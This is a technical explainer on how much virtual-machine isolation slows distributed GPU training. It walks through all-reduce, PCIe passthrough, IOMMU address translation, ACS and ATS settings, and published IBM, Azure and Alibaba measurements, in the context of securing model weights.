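# What cloud GPU virtual machines show about the cost of isolating distributed training

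## Why run training inside virtual machines, and what would it cost?

Distributed training means training one neural network on many processors at once. The processors are usually GPUs, chips that do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel, and the largest jobs use a great many of them. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes the communication software that Meta built for its Llama 4 models and for clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPUs sit in servers, commonly eight to a server. A server's software can run on bare metal, where the operating system runs directly on the hardware, or in a virtual machine, where the operating system runs on top of a hypervisor. The hypervisor is a software layer that controls which hardware and memory the virtual machine can access. The physical server with its hypervisor is called the host, and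 the operating system inside the virtual machine is called the guest.

Proposals for protecting AI models from theft call for more isolation around training, and virtual machines are a readily available way to provide it. The usual objection is that they slow training down. Cloud companies have rented out GPU virtual machines for years, and some have published performance measurements that can be used to estimate the slowdown.

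### What the GPUs exchange

A language model consists of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a copy of the weights and processes a different batch of text. From its batch it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment for each weight. The GPUs must combine their gradients before adjusting the weights, or the copies would diverge. For a model of 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, each GPU produces 16 GB of gradients at every step. Larger models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers also split the model across GPUs, which adds exchanges within each step. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) reports 202 communication operations per GPU in a single training step of Llama 8B, a small model by current standards, on only 16 GPUs.

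Every GPU in a distributed training job waits for the others, so the job runs only as fast as the slowest one. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes a job on 768 GPUs that suddenly ran almost three times slower because of a faulty power card in one of its 96 servers.

An operation in which all GPUs of a group take part is a collective operation, and the main example is the all-reduce: it adds up the data from all GPUs and leaves the result on every one of them. With four GPUs and a vector of four numbers it looks like this:

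| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPU 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8, 5, 6, 7 |
| GPU 2 | 0, 1, 0, 2 | 8, 5, 6, 7 |
| GPU 3 | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 8, 5, 6, 7 |
| GPU 4 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 8, 5, 6, 7 |

A common way to do this is to arrange the GPUs in a ring, where each sends only to the next. GPU 1 passes its first number, 1, to GPU 2, which adds its own 0 and passes the sum to GPU 3. GPU 3 adds 5 and passes 6 to GPU 4, which adds 2 and holds the finished total, 8. The GPUs sum the other three positions at the same time, starting each at a different GPU, so no link sits idle. After three steps, each GPU holds one finished total. In three more steps, the GPUs copy these totals around the ring until each has all four.

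Each GPU has by then sent six numbers, one and a half times the length of its vector. In general there are *n* − 1 steps of adding and *n* − 1 steps of copying, and each step moves one *n*th of the data, so every GPU sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the data size. That factor is the whole content of the figure that most benchmarks report. NVIDIA supplies the standard library for collective operations on its GPUs, NCCL, and with it a test program called all_reduce_perf, which times an all-reduce of a given size and prints its bus bandwidth:

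$$\text{bus bandwidth} = \frac{\text{data size}}{\text{time}} \times \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Suppose eight GPUs all-reduce 1 GB in 5 milliseconds. Dividing the data size by the time gives 200 GB/s, and multiplying that by the correction factor for eight GPUs, 1.75, gives a bus bandwidth of 350 GB/s. On equally fast links, four GPUs would show 233 GB/s before the correction and a thousand GPUs about 175 GB/s, although the links are just as busy in all three cases. The correction gives 350 GB/s for all three, a figure that can be compared with the speed of the hardware. A reply in *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, points out that the program measures only the time and that bus bandwidth is calculated from it.

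### The path through a server

Inside a server, GPUs and network cards connect to the main processor over PCIe, the standard internal connection for such devices. A hypervisor can emulate a device in software, but this is slow because every transfer goes through the host. With passthrough, the hypervisor instead gives the guest direct use of the physical GPU or network card, while a hardware unit checks the memory addresses that the device uses. A server often has fewer network cards than it needs, so a standard called SR-IOV lets one physical card appear as several virtual functions, each of which the hypervisor can pass to a guest.

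The fast way to move data between servers is RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which the network card reads and writes memory on another machine without involving either operating system. GPUDirect RDMA also lets the card read and write GPU memory without going through the server's main memory. This traffic runs over either InfiniBand, a dedicated fabric, or Ethernet, where it is called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

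Gershon and colleagues compared the direct path with TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, on Vela, IBM's cloud cluster, whose servers run as virtual machines. In an all-reduce over 1,024 GPUs with messages of 500 MB or more, they measured 20 to 30 GB/s with GPUDirect RDMA and about 6 GB/s with TCP. With TCP, the data crosses the link between processor and network card twice, once on its way from the GPU to main memory and again on its way out, and that link becomes the bottleneck. A virtual machine that forced training off the direct path would therefore make the all-reduce several times slower. Cloud providers have worked on keeping that path open from inside a virtual machine.

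### Why anyone would want the isolation

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring, for a tiny fraction of what training cost. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels for increasingly capable attackers. The third level is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and under it any code that touches the weights should have minimal attack surface and use minimal outside code. The fifth level, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, calls for storing weights on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND judged the fifth level unattainable at the time.

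Training software is far from minimal. According to RAND, developers build the machine-learning stack quickly and on unaudited dependencies, and people often find severe flaws in GPU drivers. One of RAND's examples is LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability disclosed in January 2024 that let one process read data that another process on the same machine had left in GPU memory, possibly including model weights. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the codebases of leading AI labs contain up to billions of lines.

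The most detailed proposal so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by an industry task force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It would move every system with direct access to the most sensitive weights, including training systems, into "Weight Enclaves" that run only tested, signed and individually approved code. The draft does not prescribe virtual machines, but the US government control text it builds on lists virtualization as one way to separate parts of a system. In a virtual machine, the large training stack runs in the guest and a much smaller hypervisor controls what the guest can reach, so an attacker who gets in through a flaw in a library has a second barrier to break. Whether that barrier is the right one for protecting weights is a separate question from what it costs.

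The size of the slowdown matters because labs can choose not to run training inside virtual machines. Nevo argues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals do not. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most, at the two highest security levels, about measures expected to do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. RAND also cites a precedent from ordinary web security, where websites stayed partly vulnerable to an attack called BREACH for years, in part because the fix made them much less efficient. The benefit of isolation is hard to demonstrate, since there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A slowdown is noticeable from the first day. If virtual machines cut training speed by 5 percent on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the owner loses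 the work of 5,000 of them.

Engineers had reasons to expect a performance loss of about that size or larger. Gershon and colleagues write that bare metal is generally accepted as the way to get the most performance for AI, and that virtualization has historically slowed servers down.

### What cloud machines can tell us

Cloud providers adopted virtual machines for operational convenience, not to protect model weights. According to Seelam, Mohan and colleagues in *To virtualize or not to virtualize AI Infrastructure*, a provider may hand the same server to different customers several times a day, each wanting a different operating system and software, and it is convenient to give each one a fresh virtual machine. Private clusters grew out of scientific supercomputing, where the software stays fixed for months, so they kept using bare metal.

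Cloud GPU virtual machines provide evidence that a security project could hardly afford to produce. The machines are large and current enough to be relevant. Microsoft rents a virtual machine with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, each with its own 400 Gb/s InfiniBand connection and GPUDirect RDMA, and offers to join these machines into deployments of thousands of GPUs. Commercial pressure has also pushed providers to tune their machines, which is essential. In IBM's tests, the default configuration performed poorly, and changes at every layer from the firmware to the guest raised network performance by a factor of 2 to 10. After tuning, Seelam and colleagues put the loss against bare metal at 5 percent or less. However, IBM was describing its own product, and a provider has little reason to advertise a bad result. The most useful figures compare a virtual machine with bare metal on identical hardware.

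### Three different losses

"Five percent slower" can refer to raw link speed, collective throughput or training time, and a small loss in one can accompany a large loss in another.

Raw link speed is the rate at which one network card can send a steady stream of data to another. It depends almost entirely on the hardware and the path to memory, and a virtual machine with direct access to the card may lose almost none of it.

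Collective throughput, measured as bus bandwidth, also depends on delay. In a ring of 256 servers, a piece of data crosses the network about 510 times in sequence. If virtualization adds a microsecond to each crossing, the all-reduce can take up to half a millisecond longer, even on fast links. That would add a quarter to the time of a 2-millisecond operation, but a negligible fraction to a 200-millisecond one. In IBM's figures, the same 1,024 GPUs that reached 20 to 30 GB/s on large messages reached only 2 GB/s on 8 MB messages. Neither a link-speed test nor an all-reduce benchmark run only at the largest message size would show these effects.

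The cluster's owner pays for training time, which depends on how much of the communication is exposed, meaning that no computation runs at the same time to hide it. Suppose a 10-second step includes 4 seconds of communication, 3 of which are hidden by computation. If collective throughput falls by 10 percent, the exposed second becomes 1.11 seconds and the step grows by about 1 percent, as long as the rest still fits behind the computation. Real jobs mix exposed and hidden communication. Si and colleagues report that the exchanges from splitting individual layers across GPUs are often fully exposed but stay on the fastest links, while the gradient exchange is much larger and often well hidden. They also cut the time of a Llama 4 training step by up to 12 percent with a better communication library, which is more than the whole loss IBM attributes to virtualization.

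Bonato and colleagues studied how much training jobs can differ in their sensitivity to network speed. They recorded real training runs and calculated how long a step would take on a faster or slower network if the computation stayed the same. For Llama 70B on 128 GPUs, going from 100 to 200 Gb/s per link roughly halved the step time, but for Grok-1, a 314-billion-weight model on 4,096 GPUs, bandwidth made almost no difference. These times are calculated lower bounds that leave out congestion, though the calculation came within 10 percent of the measured time at 4,096 GPUs. These results suggest that a 5 percent loss of bandwidth could slow the Llama job by close to 5 percent at the slower link speeds and have almost no effect on the Grok job.

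The best-documented example of IBM's own 5 percent figure is a translation model that processed 147,000 words per second on bare metal and 140,000 in a virtual machine. That run used a single server, so its GPUs exchanged no data over the network. IBM also ran the model on two servers, with similar speeds in both environments, but two servers form a very short ring, so the result may not hold for larger clusters.

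## How does data travel between GPUs through a virtual machine, and where can it slow down?

IBM's small performance loss on one or two servers can stay small on a thousand only if the hypervisor doesn't handle the traffic between GPUs. In cloud GPU machines it mostly doesn't. It sets up the path when the virtual machine starts and takes no part in later transfers. Virtualization still affects training, because the network card has to translate memory addresses twice instead of once, and the hardware check that makes this safe can send the data over a much slower route.

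### One block of gradients on bare metal

Suppose a GPU has to send a 4 MB block of gradients to a GPU in the next server. (GPUs in the same server exchange data over separate fast links called NVLink, so the path described here matters only between servers.) VMware's *Deploy Distributed LLM Inference with GPUDirect RDMA over InfiniBand* describes a typical server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, eight fast network cards (one for each GPU), and four PCIe switches that connect the GPUs and cards to each other and to the processors. Every device has its own range of addresses in the server's memory map. A PCIe switch forwards each request to the device whose range contains the requested address, so a network card can read a GPU's memory by requesting an address in that GPU's range.

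Before the first transfer, the training program registers its buffer with the network card. The card's driver finds out where the buffer physically lies and writes the answer into a memory translation table on the card. The program also sets up a send queue and a receive queue for each connection. To send the block, software on the processor puts a short request into the send queue and writes to a register on the card, the "doorbell", to start the transfer. The hardware does the rest:

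1. The card looks up the buffer's physical address in its table.
2. It sends read requests for that address over PCIe, and the switch forwards them to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns the data through the same switch, and the card sends it out in packets.
4. The card in the other server looks up the destination in its own table and writes the data into the receiving GPU.

This is the GPUDirect RDMA path.

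### The same block in a virtual machine

Before any of this can happen in a virtual machine, the hypervisor must do three things. It makes the registers of the GPU and the network card visible inside the guest, so that the guest's drivers can operate them. It loads the IOMMU, the hardware that checks the addresses devices use, with a table of the memory that this guest's devices may reach. It also pins the guest's memory, so that the host can't move it while a device is writing to it. *Alibaba Stellar*, by Lu, Gao and colleagues, reports that pinning 1.6 TB typically took 390 seconds on Alibaba's cloud for guests that are "secure containers", lightweight virtual machines that each run their own Linux kernel. Pinning delays the machine's startup but doesn't slow the training steps.

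Once the guest is running, the transfer follows the same four steps. The guest writes to the doorbell, the write goes directly to the card, and the card fetches the data from the GPU. *Vela* (Mohan, Walkup and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement on IBM's cluster, where each guest directly uses its GPUs and virtual functions on the network cards, so it bypasses the hypervisor's networking software.

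NVIDIA's *RDG for Virtualizing GPU-Accelerated HPC and AI Workloads on OpenStack Cloud* (2022) reports 194 Gb/s over a 200 Gb/s InfiniBand link between two A100 GPUs in virtual machines on different servers. The test sent a steady stream of 32 KB messages between only those two GPUs, so it measured raw link speed rather than collective throughput.

### Two translations instead of one

Programs on any modern computer use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to physical ones. A virtual machine adds a layer. The guest operating system manages what looks to it like physical memory, but the hypervisor has placed that memory somewhere else in the real machine. A buffer therefore has three addresses:

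- its guest virtual address, which the training program uses;
- its guest physical address, which the guest operating system assigns;
- its host physical address, where the data really is.

On bare metal, the driver writes the real memory address into the card's table, so one lookup is enough. As Lu and colleagues explain, a driver inside a guest has access only to the guest physical address. It writes that address into the table, and the IOMMU then has to translate it into the real one.

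In this example with small, invented numbers, memory comes in pages of 1,000 bytes, and the GPU has host physical addresses 90,000 to 99,999. The training program is about to send data that starts at guest virtual address 70,123.

| Kind of address | Value | What translates it further |
|---|---|---|
| Guest virtual | 70,123 | The memory translation table on the network card |
| Guest physical | 20,123 | The IOMMU, or the card's cache of earlier answers |
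| Host physical | 90,123 | Nothing: this is the real location, in GPU memory |

The card's table maps page 70 to page 20, which turns 70,123 into 20,123. The card sends the IOMMU a translation request for page 20. The hypervisor has mapped this guest's page 20 to page 90, so the IOMMU returns 90. The card stores this translation in its translation cache and requests the data at 90,123, and the PCIe switch forwards the request to the GPU. The next time the card needs data from page 20, it uses the cached translation instead of sending the IOMMU another request.

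The IOMMU also provides the isolation. Another guest on the same host can have its own page 20, which the IOMMU maps to different memory. If software in the first guest tells the card to read guest physical address 35,000 and the hypervisor has made no entry for page 35, the request fails. Whatever a guest writes into its card's table, the card can reach only the memory that the hypervisor has assigned to that guest.

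### Why the security check blocks the direct path

The IOMMU sits in the root complex, the part of the processor where the PCIe connections meet. The short route from network card to GPU runs through a PCIe switch without reaching the root complex, so the IOMMU would not check requests on that route. A card controlled by one guest could then read or write another device on the same switch by using the right address.

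Access Control Services (ACS), a feature of PCIe switches and ports, closes this gap by sending all traffic between devices up to the root complex. This removes the advantage of GPUDirect RDMA, which is the short route between the GPU and the network card. VMware writes that the detour can cut two-way bandwidth by half or more. Suppose a server sends 50 GB/s and receives 50 GB/s at the same time through one network card. On the short route, none of this data crosses the link between the switch and the processor. On the detour, both streams travel up that link and back down, so it has to carry 100 GB/s in each direction. If the link can carry only 50 GB/s each way, both streams drop to half speed, and they drop further if other devices share the link.

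Owners of bare-metal servers can turn the check off by disabling ACS. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, a guide for NCCL users, recommends this because ACS can slow communication badly or make it hang. Virtual machines need ACS to function, so the guide recommends that their operators enable Address Translation Services (ATS) on the network cards instead.

The translation cache in the example uses ATS, which lets a card obtain a translation from the IOMMU in advance, keep it, and mark later requests as already translated. Lu and colleagues describe the mark as a two-bit field in each PCIe request. The switch sends requests marked "untranslated" up to the root complex and forwards those marked "translated" directly to the GPU. The IOMMU still checks every page the card uses, but once per cached translation instead of once per request. Isolation therefore depends partly on the card, because the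 switch forwards requests marked "translated" without checking whether the translation is genuine.

The direct path works only if several settings are correct, and some of the defaults are not. The *Appendix* to NVIDIA's guide for virtualized GPU servers shows that ATS is off by default on NVIDIA network cards, and that the host must reboot after an administrator turns it on. On the switches, the ACS settings that redirect ordinary requests and exempt translated ones must be on, and the setting that blocks translated requests must be off. The switches lose this configuration at every reboot, so NVIDIA supplies a script to restore it. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* gives the same basic rule, that ACS may be on in virtualized environments as long as ATS is on too.

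IBM's engineers found more faults in this path. According to Mohan and colleagues, virtual functions did not inherit the ATS setting from the physical card, and a Linux kernel bug caused ATS to fail again when a virtual machine started. Running the host's IOMMU in a stricter mode avoided the bug and had no significant effect on GPU work or GPUDirect RDMA. Alibaba uses the same mode on one of its server models, where Lu and colleagues found that it slowed the host's ordinary TCP traffic. IBM's development cluster also crashed as soon as GPUDirect RDMA traffic started, because the tool that reset the GPUs between customers had wiped settings on the PCIe switch without notifying the hypervisor.

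A wrong setting often slows training rather than crashing it, because the data takes a longer route between GPUs. An operator who compares a badly configured virtual machine with bare metal would then measure a large "virtualization overhead" that a few configuration changes could remove.

### Other places where speed is lost

**Small memory pages can slow transfers.** In Alibaba's experience, the network card's translation cache holds tens of thousands of entries. If each entry covers a 4 KB page, 30,000 entries cover about 120 MB of an H100's 80 GB. With 2 MB pages, they cover about 60 GB. When a page is not in the cache, the card must query the IOMMU again and wait. Lu and colleagues saw throughput fall by about a fifth in a test designed to cause these misses with 4 KB pages. They also built a network card that avoids the problem for GPU memory by storing the final host address in its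 main translation table, which has far more room than the cache.

Page size affects the processor too, because a guest's accesses to main memory also go through two layers of translation. The usual remedy is for the hypervisor to back the guest's memory with large pages, called huge pages in Linux. Mohan and colleagues list this among the main changes that brought single-server performance close to bare metal.

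**Processor and memory placement.** A GPU server usually has two processors, each with its own memory, GPUs and network cards. Each group is called a NUMA node (for "non-uniform memory access") because a processor reaches its own memory faster than the other processor's. If a hypervisor moves a guest's virtual processors around freely, or presents the two nodes to the guest as one, a program can end up running on one processor while using a GPU attached to the other. Tying each virtual processor to a physical core and showing the guest the real division between nodes fixes this. In NVIDIA's sample configuration for a server with 96 cores, the guest has 88 virtual processors, 44 on each node, each fixed to a core on the matching physical processor. The other eight cores are not allocated to the guest, a small loss of processing capacity from virtualization that network benchmarks do not measure.

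**Interrupts.** Devices use interrupts to signal the processor, for example when data has arrived. Modern processors can deliver an interrupt from a passed-through device directly to the guest, without stopping to run the hypervisor. On the first version of Vela, which still used TCP between servers, some training steps took up to several seconds longer than they should have. Because every GPU waits for the slowest, even rare delays of this kind hold up the whole job. Mohan and colleagues traced them to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, which sometimes lost interrupts because of a timing bug. Reducing the number of network channels made the delays rarer but also lowered the available bandwidth. IBM solved the problem by copying an existing fix from newer Linux kernels into its older production version.

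NCCL chooses a network card for each GPU based on the PCIe layout that the operating system reports. A hypervisor may present a simplified layout that omits the switches, so NCCL cannot determine which card is next to which GPU. When this happened on Vela, NCCL sent the data through the root complex even though a direct path existed, and all-reduce ran about as slowly as it does over RDMA without GPUDirect.

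One remedy is for the hypervisor to build a virtual PCIe layout that matches the physical one, as NVIDIA requires in its *Performance Requirements* for cloud providers. The other is for the operator to supply a topology file, a short description of the layout that NCCL reads instead of relying on what it finds. *Performance at Scale* (Affaticati, Rastegari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's files specify which GPUs, network cards and processor cores belong to which NUMA node, which card goes with which GPU, and how fast the links between GPUs are. A topology file lets NCCL make the choice it would have made on bare metal, without giving the guest any new access to hardware. The remedy can also become less effective as NCCL changes. Mohan and colleagues saw performance in their virtual machines drop with some newer versions of NCCL, which users received without noticing because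 PyTorch, the software they trained with, comes with its own copy.

**Encapsulation between tenants.** A cloud provider has to keep its customers' traffic apart on a shared network. On Ethernet, providers often use VxLAN, which wraps each packet in an outer packet that identifies the customer's virtual network. If the host's processor wrapped the packets, they would again have to pass through host software. The network card therefore wraps them in hardware, following rules that software on the host installs for each connection. On Vela, this software handles short-lived connections itself but moves RDMA connections into the card's hardware immediately.

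The rules can still slow the traffic down. Lu and colleagues found RDMA packets with unusually high latency because the card had to check a list of TCP rules before it reached the RDMA rules. In another case, two virtual functions on the same server could not communicate by RDMA at all. The driver had set the hardware addresses to zero, as if the traffic would stay inside the server, but the packets had to pass through an outside switch, which discarded them as corrupt. To address these problems, Alibaba separated RDMA from other traffic altogether.

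InfiniBand separates customers with partition keys, numbers that mark which group a packet belongs to, so it does not need the extra wrapping. In NVIDIA's OpenStack design, a central fabric manager creates a key for each customer's network and assigns the virtual machines' ports to it, so the host software doesn't have to maintain wrapping rules for each connection.

Some losses come from the server's firmware. When IBM moved to a newer generation of Intel processors, GPUDirect RDMA failed completely with the IOMMU on, and the engineers had to get updated firmware from the server's manufacturer. They learned that manufacturers commonly do not test their AI servers for virtualization, or test them only with VMware and the hypervisors of the largest cloud companies. A lab running its own open-source hypervisor under a training cluster should expect to repeat some of this work with each new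 generation of hardware. It could not copy a large provider's solution, because the major clouds do not publish their hypervisor changes or settings, according to IBM Research's summary of a 2024 talk.

### The Azure H100 machine

Microsoft's ND H100 v5, used in several of the published benchmarks, has eight GPUs, each with a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand connection. Together these connections carry 3.2 Tb/s, or 400 GB/s, in each direction. *Decoding Azure's NCCL Topology Files*, a blog post by a user who examined a running machine from the inside, reports that the guest has two NUMA nodes, each with 48 processor cores, about 957 GB of memory, four GPUs and four InfiniBand cards. The InfiniBand cards appear as virtual functions, so the guest does not control the physical cards, and it cannot read their link speed. Another virtual function carries ordinary Ethernet traffic.

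Inside the guest, the eight GPUs and eight InfiniBand cards appear as a flat list with no PCIe switches. Microsoft's topology file (about 3 KB) adds the missing structure by describing eight fictitious bridges at deliberately invalid addresses, each with one GPU and one card attached. A script written for the blog post rebuilt the file exactly from information available in the guest. NCCL finds the file automatically on Microsoft's own system images for AI work. Ordinary images lack the file, so NCCL infers the layout itself, without any warning. Each card then often reaches only about 250 Gb/s, compared with about 370 Gb/s with the file, according to estimates in the post. These figures are rough because the post's own test used a single virtual machine, where almost all the traffic stays on NVLink.

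It is unclear what hardware connects the GPUs to the network cards. The blog post assumes that the server has PCIe switches which the hypervisor hides. Affaticati and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, write that this machine has no PCIe switch, and give this as one reason to expect 330 GB/s of bus bandwidth by default when the network could carry 400. They may be describing only what the guest sees. If they mean the physical server, data between a GPU and its card has to pass through the processor with or without a hypervisor, so there is no direct path for virtualization to block. Azure's results would then be weaker evidence about servers with switches, like the ones VMware and IBM describe.

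The hypervisor belongs to Microsoft, which lists nested virtualization (running a second hypervisor inside the guest) as unsupported on this machine. A lab that rents the machine gets a boundary between its training software and Microsoft's host, but cannot use virtual machines to add boundaries inside the guest.

### Can guests use in-network reduction?

An all-reduce can be faster if the network switches sum the data as it passes through, as they do with NVIDIA's SHARP. Each GPU then sends its data only once, instead of almost twice as in a large ring, and receives the finished total. Microsoft says SHARP doubles effective bandwidth on its AI clusters. Virtual machines that could not use SHARP could lose much of their collective throughput, even if virtualization did not otherwise slow data transfer.

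There are two versions of summing data in the switches, and ND H100 v5 guests can certainly use the one that works inside a server. Affaticati and colleagues measured a bus bandwidth of 481 GB/s among the eight GPUs of one virtual machine, although each GPU's NVLink connection carries only 450 GB/s in each direction. The result can exceed the link speed because the bus bandwidth formula assumes that each GPU sends nearly twice its data, but each GPU sends less when the NVLink switches do the sums.

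The evidence for SHARP on the InfiniBand network between servers is weaker. Affaticati and colleagues publish the settings that turn it on for this machine and its predecessor, which suggests that some guests can use it. In the blog post's test, NCCL's log marked all eight InfiniBand cards as supporting SHARP. But the test ran within one virtual machine, so the log shows only that the cards and software support SHARP, not whether the switches do. SHARP also needs the Aggregation Manager, a program that runs centrally for the whole network and is outside a guest's control. Partition keys can also cause problems, since NVIDIA lists a known issue in which part of the SHARP software works only with the default key.

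Guests can probably use SHARP between servers on at least some Azure clusters, but how much they benefit is unknown. In Microsoft's published results for several machines, bus bandwidth on 32 to 1,024 GPUs was between 354 and 367 GB/s, below the network's 400 GB/s, so these runs show no sign of the gain that SHARP can bring. The article reporting them does not give training speeds with and without SHARP. This uncertainty matters for any comparison with bare metal, because a bare-metal cluster that uses SHARP could be faster than a virtual one that does not, for reasons unrelated to the hypervisor.

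## How much all-reduce throughput is lost against the same server without a hypervisor?

A well-tuned virtual machine probably loses less than 10 percent of its all-reduce throughput on large messages, judging by the closest published comparison, which IBM ran on 32 GPUs. Before tuning, IBM's virtual machines lost most of their throughput. The comparison does not show the loss for small messages or large clusters. Two tests of single servers found bigger losses, but mostly in parts of the machine that an all-reduce over the direct path does not use.

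### IBM's comparison on 32 GPUs

Mohan and colleagues ran the comparison while building Vela. They used four servers, each with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Vela's production servers have four 100 Gb/s network connections each, but for this test they enabled eight, so each server could send 100 GB/s in total. Inside the virtual machines, the connections were virtual functions. They ran NCCL's all-reduce on bare metal, and then compared that with virtual machines before and after tuning.

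In each configuration, the data travelled over TCP, over RoCE through the server's main memory, or over RoCE with GPUDirect, which sends data straight from GPU memory. NCCL used one, two, four or eight of the connections, and the messages came in eleven sizes from 8 KB to 8.6 GB. These combinations give 396 measurements, 132 of them with GPUDirect.

Across all configurations, the highest throughput was 14.4 GB/s over TCP, 16.5 GB/s over plain RoCE and 97.1 GB/s with GPUDirect, which is 97 percent of what the eight connections can carry. Mohan and colleagues conclude that tuned virtual machines can come close to bare-metal performance.

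The untuned virtual machines were far slower with GPUDirect. They performed about as they did with plain RoCE, because NCCL sent the data through the processor's root complex. Their throughput for large messages on eight connections was roughly a sixth of what the direct path can deliver. Tuning helped more as the engineers added connections, which fits this explanation, because the longer route can carry the 12.5 GB/s that one connection needs but not the 100 GB/s that eight need.

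The TCP and plain RoCE results show little about the hypervisor's effect on throughput. With both, data must cross a slower, older-generation PCIe link between the processor and the PCIe switches, which limits throughput on bare metal and virtual machines alike. Only the GPUDirect runs had a path fast enough to expose a loss in the virtual machine.

IBM's often-repeated factor of 2 to 10 comes from an earlier, smaller test in which Seelam and colleagues compared default and tuned virtual machines on two servers. The factor measures how much tuning improved network throughput rather than how much virtualization reduced it. If the tuned machines also matched bare metal in that test, the machines with default settings lost 50% to 90% of their network throughput.

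A test of link speed alone would have missed much of this loss. Mohan and colleagues first measured ordinary TCP transfers from inside the virtual machines and got within about 2 percent of the hardware's limit. Plain RoCE transfers also came close to full speed, but only after more work, including changes to the server's BIOS, the network card's firmware, the PCIe settings and the guest. Collective operations on the same machines then performed much worse. To fix this, the engineers had to turn on ATS for the virtual functions, load an NVIDIA driver module for GPUDirect after every restart of the virtual machine, and give NCCL a file describing the PCIe layout.

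### How close is "close to bare metal"?

Mohan and colleagues present the all-reduce results as a heat map, with colour showing throughput. The only throughput numbers on it are the ends of the colour scale, 0.2 and 97.1 GB/s for GPUDirect, and the text doesn't give the percentage gap between the tuned virtual machines and bare metal. The appendix describes a public repository with setup instructions, benchmark programs and code for crashing the hypervisor, but it lists no raw measurements.

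A reader can tell a cell at 97 GB/s from one at 80 by eye, but probably not from one at 92. For large messages, the map therefore supports a loss between zero and perhaps 10 percent, but not a figure as exact as 2 percent.

The map shows almost nothing about the smallest messages. If the colour scale is linear, cells at 0.2 and 0.4 GB/s look identical. An 8 KB all-reduce on 32 GPUs takes about 80 microseconds at 0.2 GB/s and 40 at 0.4 GB/s, so a virtual machine could double the operation's time without visibly changing the map. This matters because any extra delay per transfer would show up most in small messages.

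Real training jobs mostly send messages well above 8 KB, but often not very large ones. PyTorch's standard method for combining gradients collects them in buckets of 25 MB by default and starts an all-reduce whenever one is full. IBM also experimented with the number of queue pairs, the send and receive queues of an RDMA connection. Splitting each message over more queue pairs sped up the all-reduce for large messages and slowed it down for small ones. A training job with a 13-billion-weight model on 448 GPUs stopped speeding up at about eight queue pairs and then slowed down. Mohan and colleagues infer that the job's messages were towards the lower end of the range they had tested, 8 MB to 2 GB.

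Users can partly work around such delays. When IBM trained BERT-Large, an older language model with about 340 million weights, on 128 GPUs over TCP, raising the bucket size to about 200 MB helped. The job then made fewer, larger exchanges, so the delay of each transfer mattered less.

The number of servers matters for the same reason, and four is very few. In Vela's production virtual machines, the throughput of a 64 MB all-reduce fell by about 78 percent between 16 and 1,752 GPUs. Much of that drop would happen on bare metal too, because a longer ring requires more sequential transfers. But IBM published no bare-metal run at that size, so the loss from virtualization could still grow with the cluster.

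### What the training runs add

Mohan and colleagues trained two models on all 32 GPUs, NMT-12 (the translation model from IBM's earlier tests) and a language model built with NVIDIA's Megatron software. They again varied the path and the number of connections, and training on the virtual machines stayed within about 5 percent of bare metal.

This is limited evidence about all-reduce, because a slow network does not always slow training much. In another experiment, IBM trained the T5 11B language model on 256 GPUs. With the largest batches, TCP gave about 92 percent of the training speed of GPUDirect, even though GPUDirect's peak all-reduce throughput on Vela is about five times higher. With the smallest batches, only GPUDirect gave good training speed.

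The 5 percent figure from IBM's training tests is also hard to interpret. When Gershon and colleagues compared software containers with plain virtual machines on Vela, they treated differences under 5 percent as within the margin of error. By that standard, the loss from virtualization is indistinguishable from zero.

The tests may also understate the loss. In some single-server runs, the virtual machine was faster than bare metal. Seelam and colleagues attribute this to settings such as large memory pages, which virtual machines typically use by default and IBM's bare-metal server did not. The bare-metal server was therefore not fully tuned, and a lab that tuned its bare-metal servers as carefully as its virtual machines might see a somewhat larger gap.

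### The faults behind the large losses

IBM's engineers ran into several faults that reduced throughput by far more than 5 percent. Some came from virtualization, while others came from firmware or link settings that can also slow a bare-metal server. An estimate of the throughput lost to isolation should exclude losses that would also occur on bare metal.

| Fault on Vela | Effect | Cause | Possible on bare metal? |
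|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL misread the PCIe layout | All-reduce as slow as without GPUDirect | Incomplete layout inside the guest | No |
| ATS off on virtual functions | No GPUDirect in the guest | Linux kernel bug | No |
| Lost interrupts | Some training steps several seconds longer | Bug in the KVM hypervisor | No |
| Rate limit on the host's traffic | All-reduce throughput down by up to 90 percent | Network card firmware | Only with a similar rate limit on a shared card |
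| Faulty PCIe reads | GPUDirect failed completely | Processor and BIOS | Only with the IOMMU on |
| Poor automatic choice of PCIe link settings | All-reduce throughput down by up to about 25 percent | Link setting | Yes |
| PCIe links stuck at a low speed | Jobs slower by a few percent to a factor of 2 | Unknown | Probably |

Other companies' cloud virtual machines have the same trouble with the PCIe layout as IBM's. *How To Validate Infiniband Performance with RCCL All Reduce Test*, a guide from Crusoe, a cloud company that rents out AMD GPUs, warns that a virtual machine, unlike bare metal, cannot detect the layout automatically, so Crusoe includes a layout file in its system image. Nebius, another cloud company, provides a file for its H100 virtual machines, and Azure's H100 machines also need one. IBM's engineers identified the problem by analysing PCIe traffic from the hypervisor, which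 a customer renting a virtual machine cannot do. NCCL also had problems with two-port network cards, which a layout file solved too.

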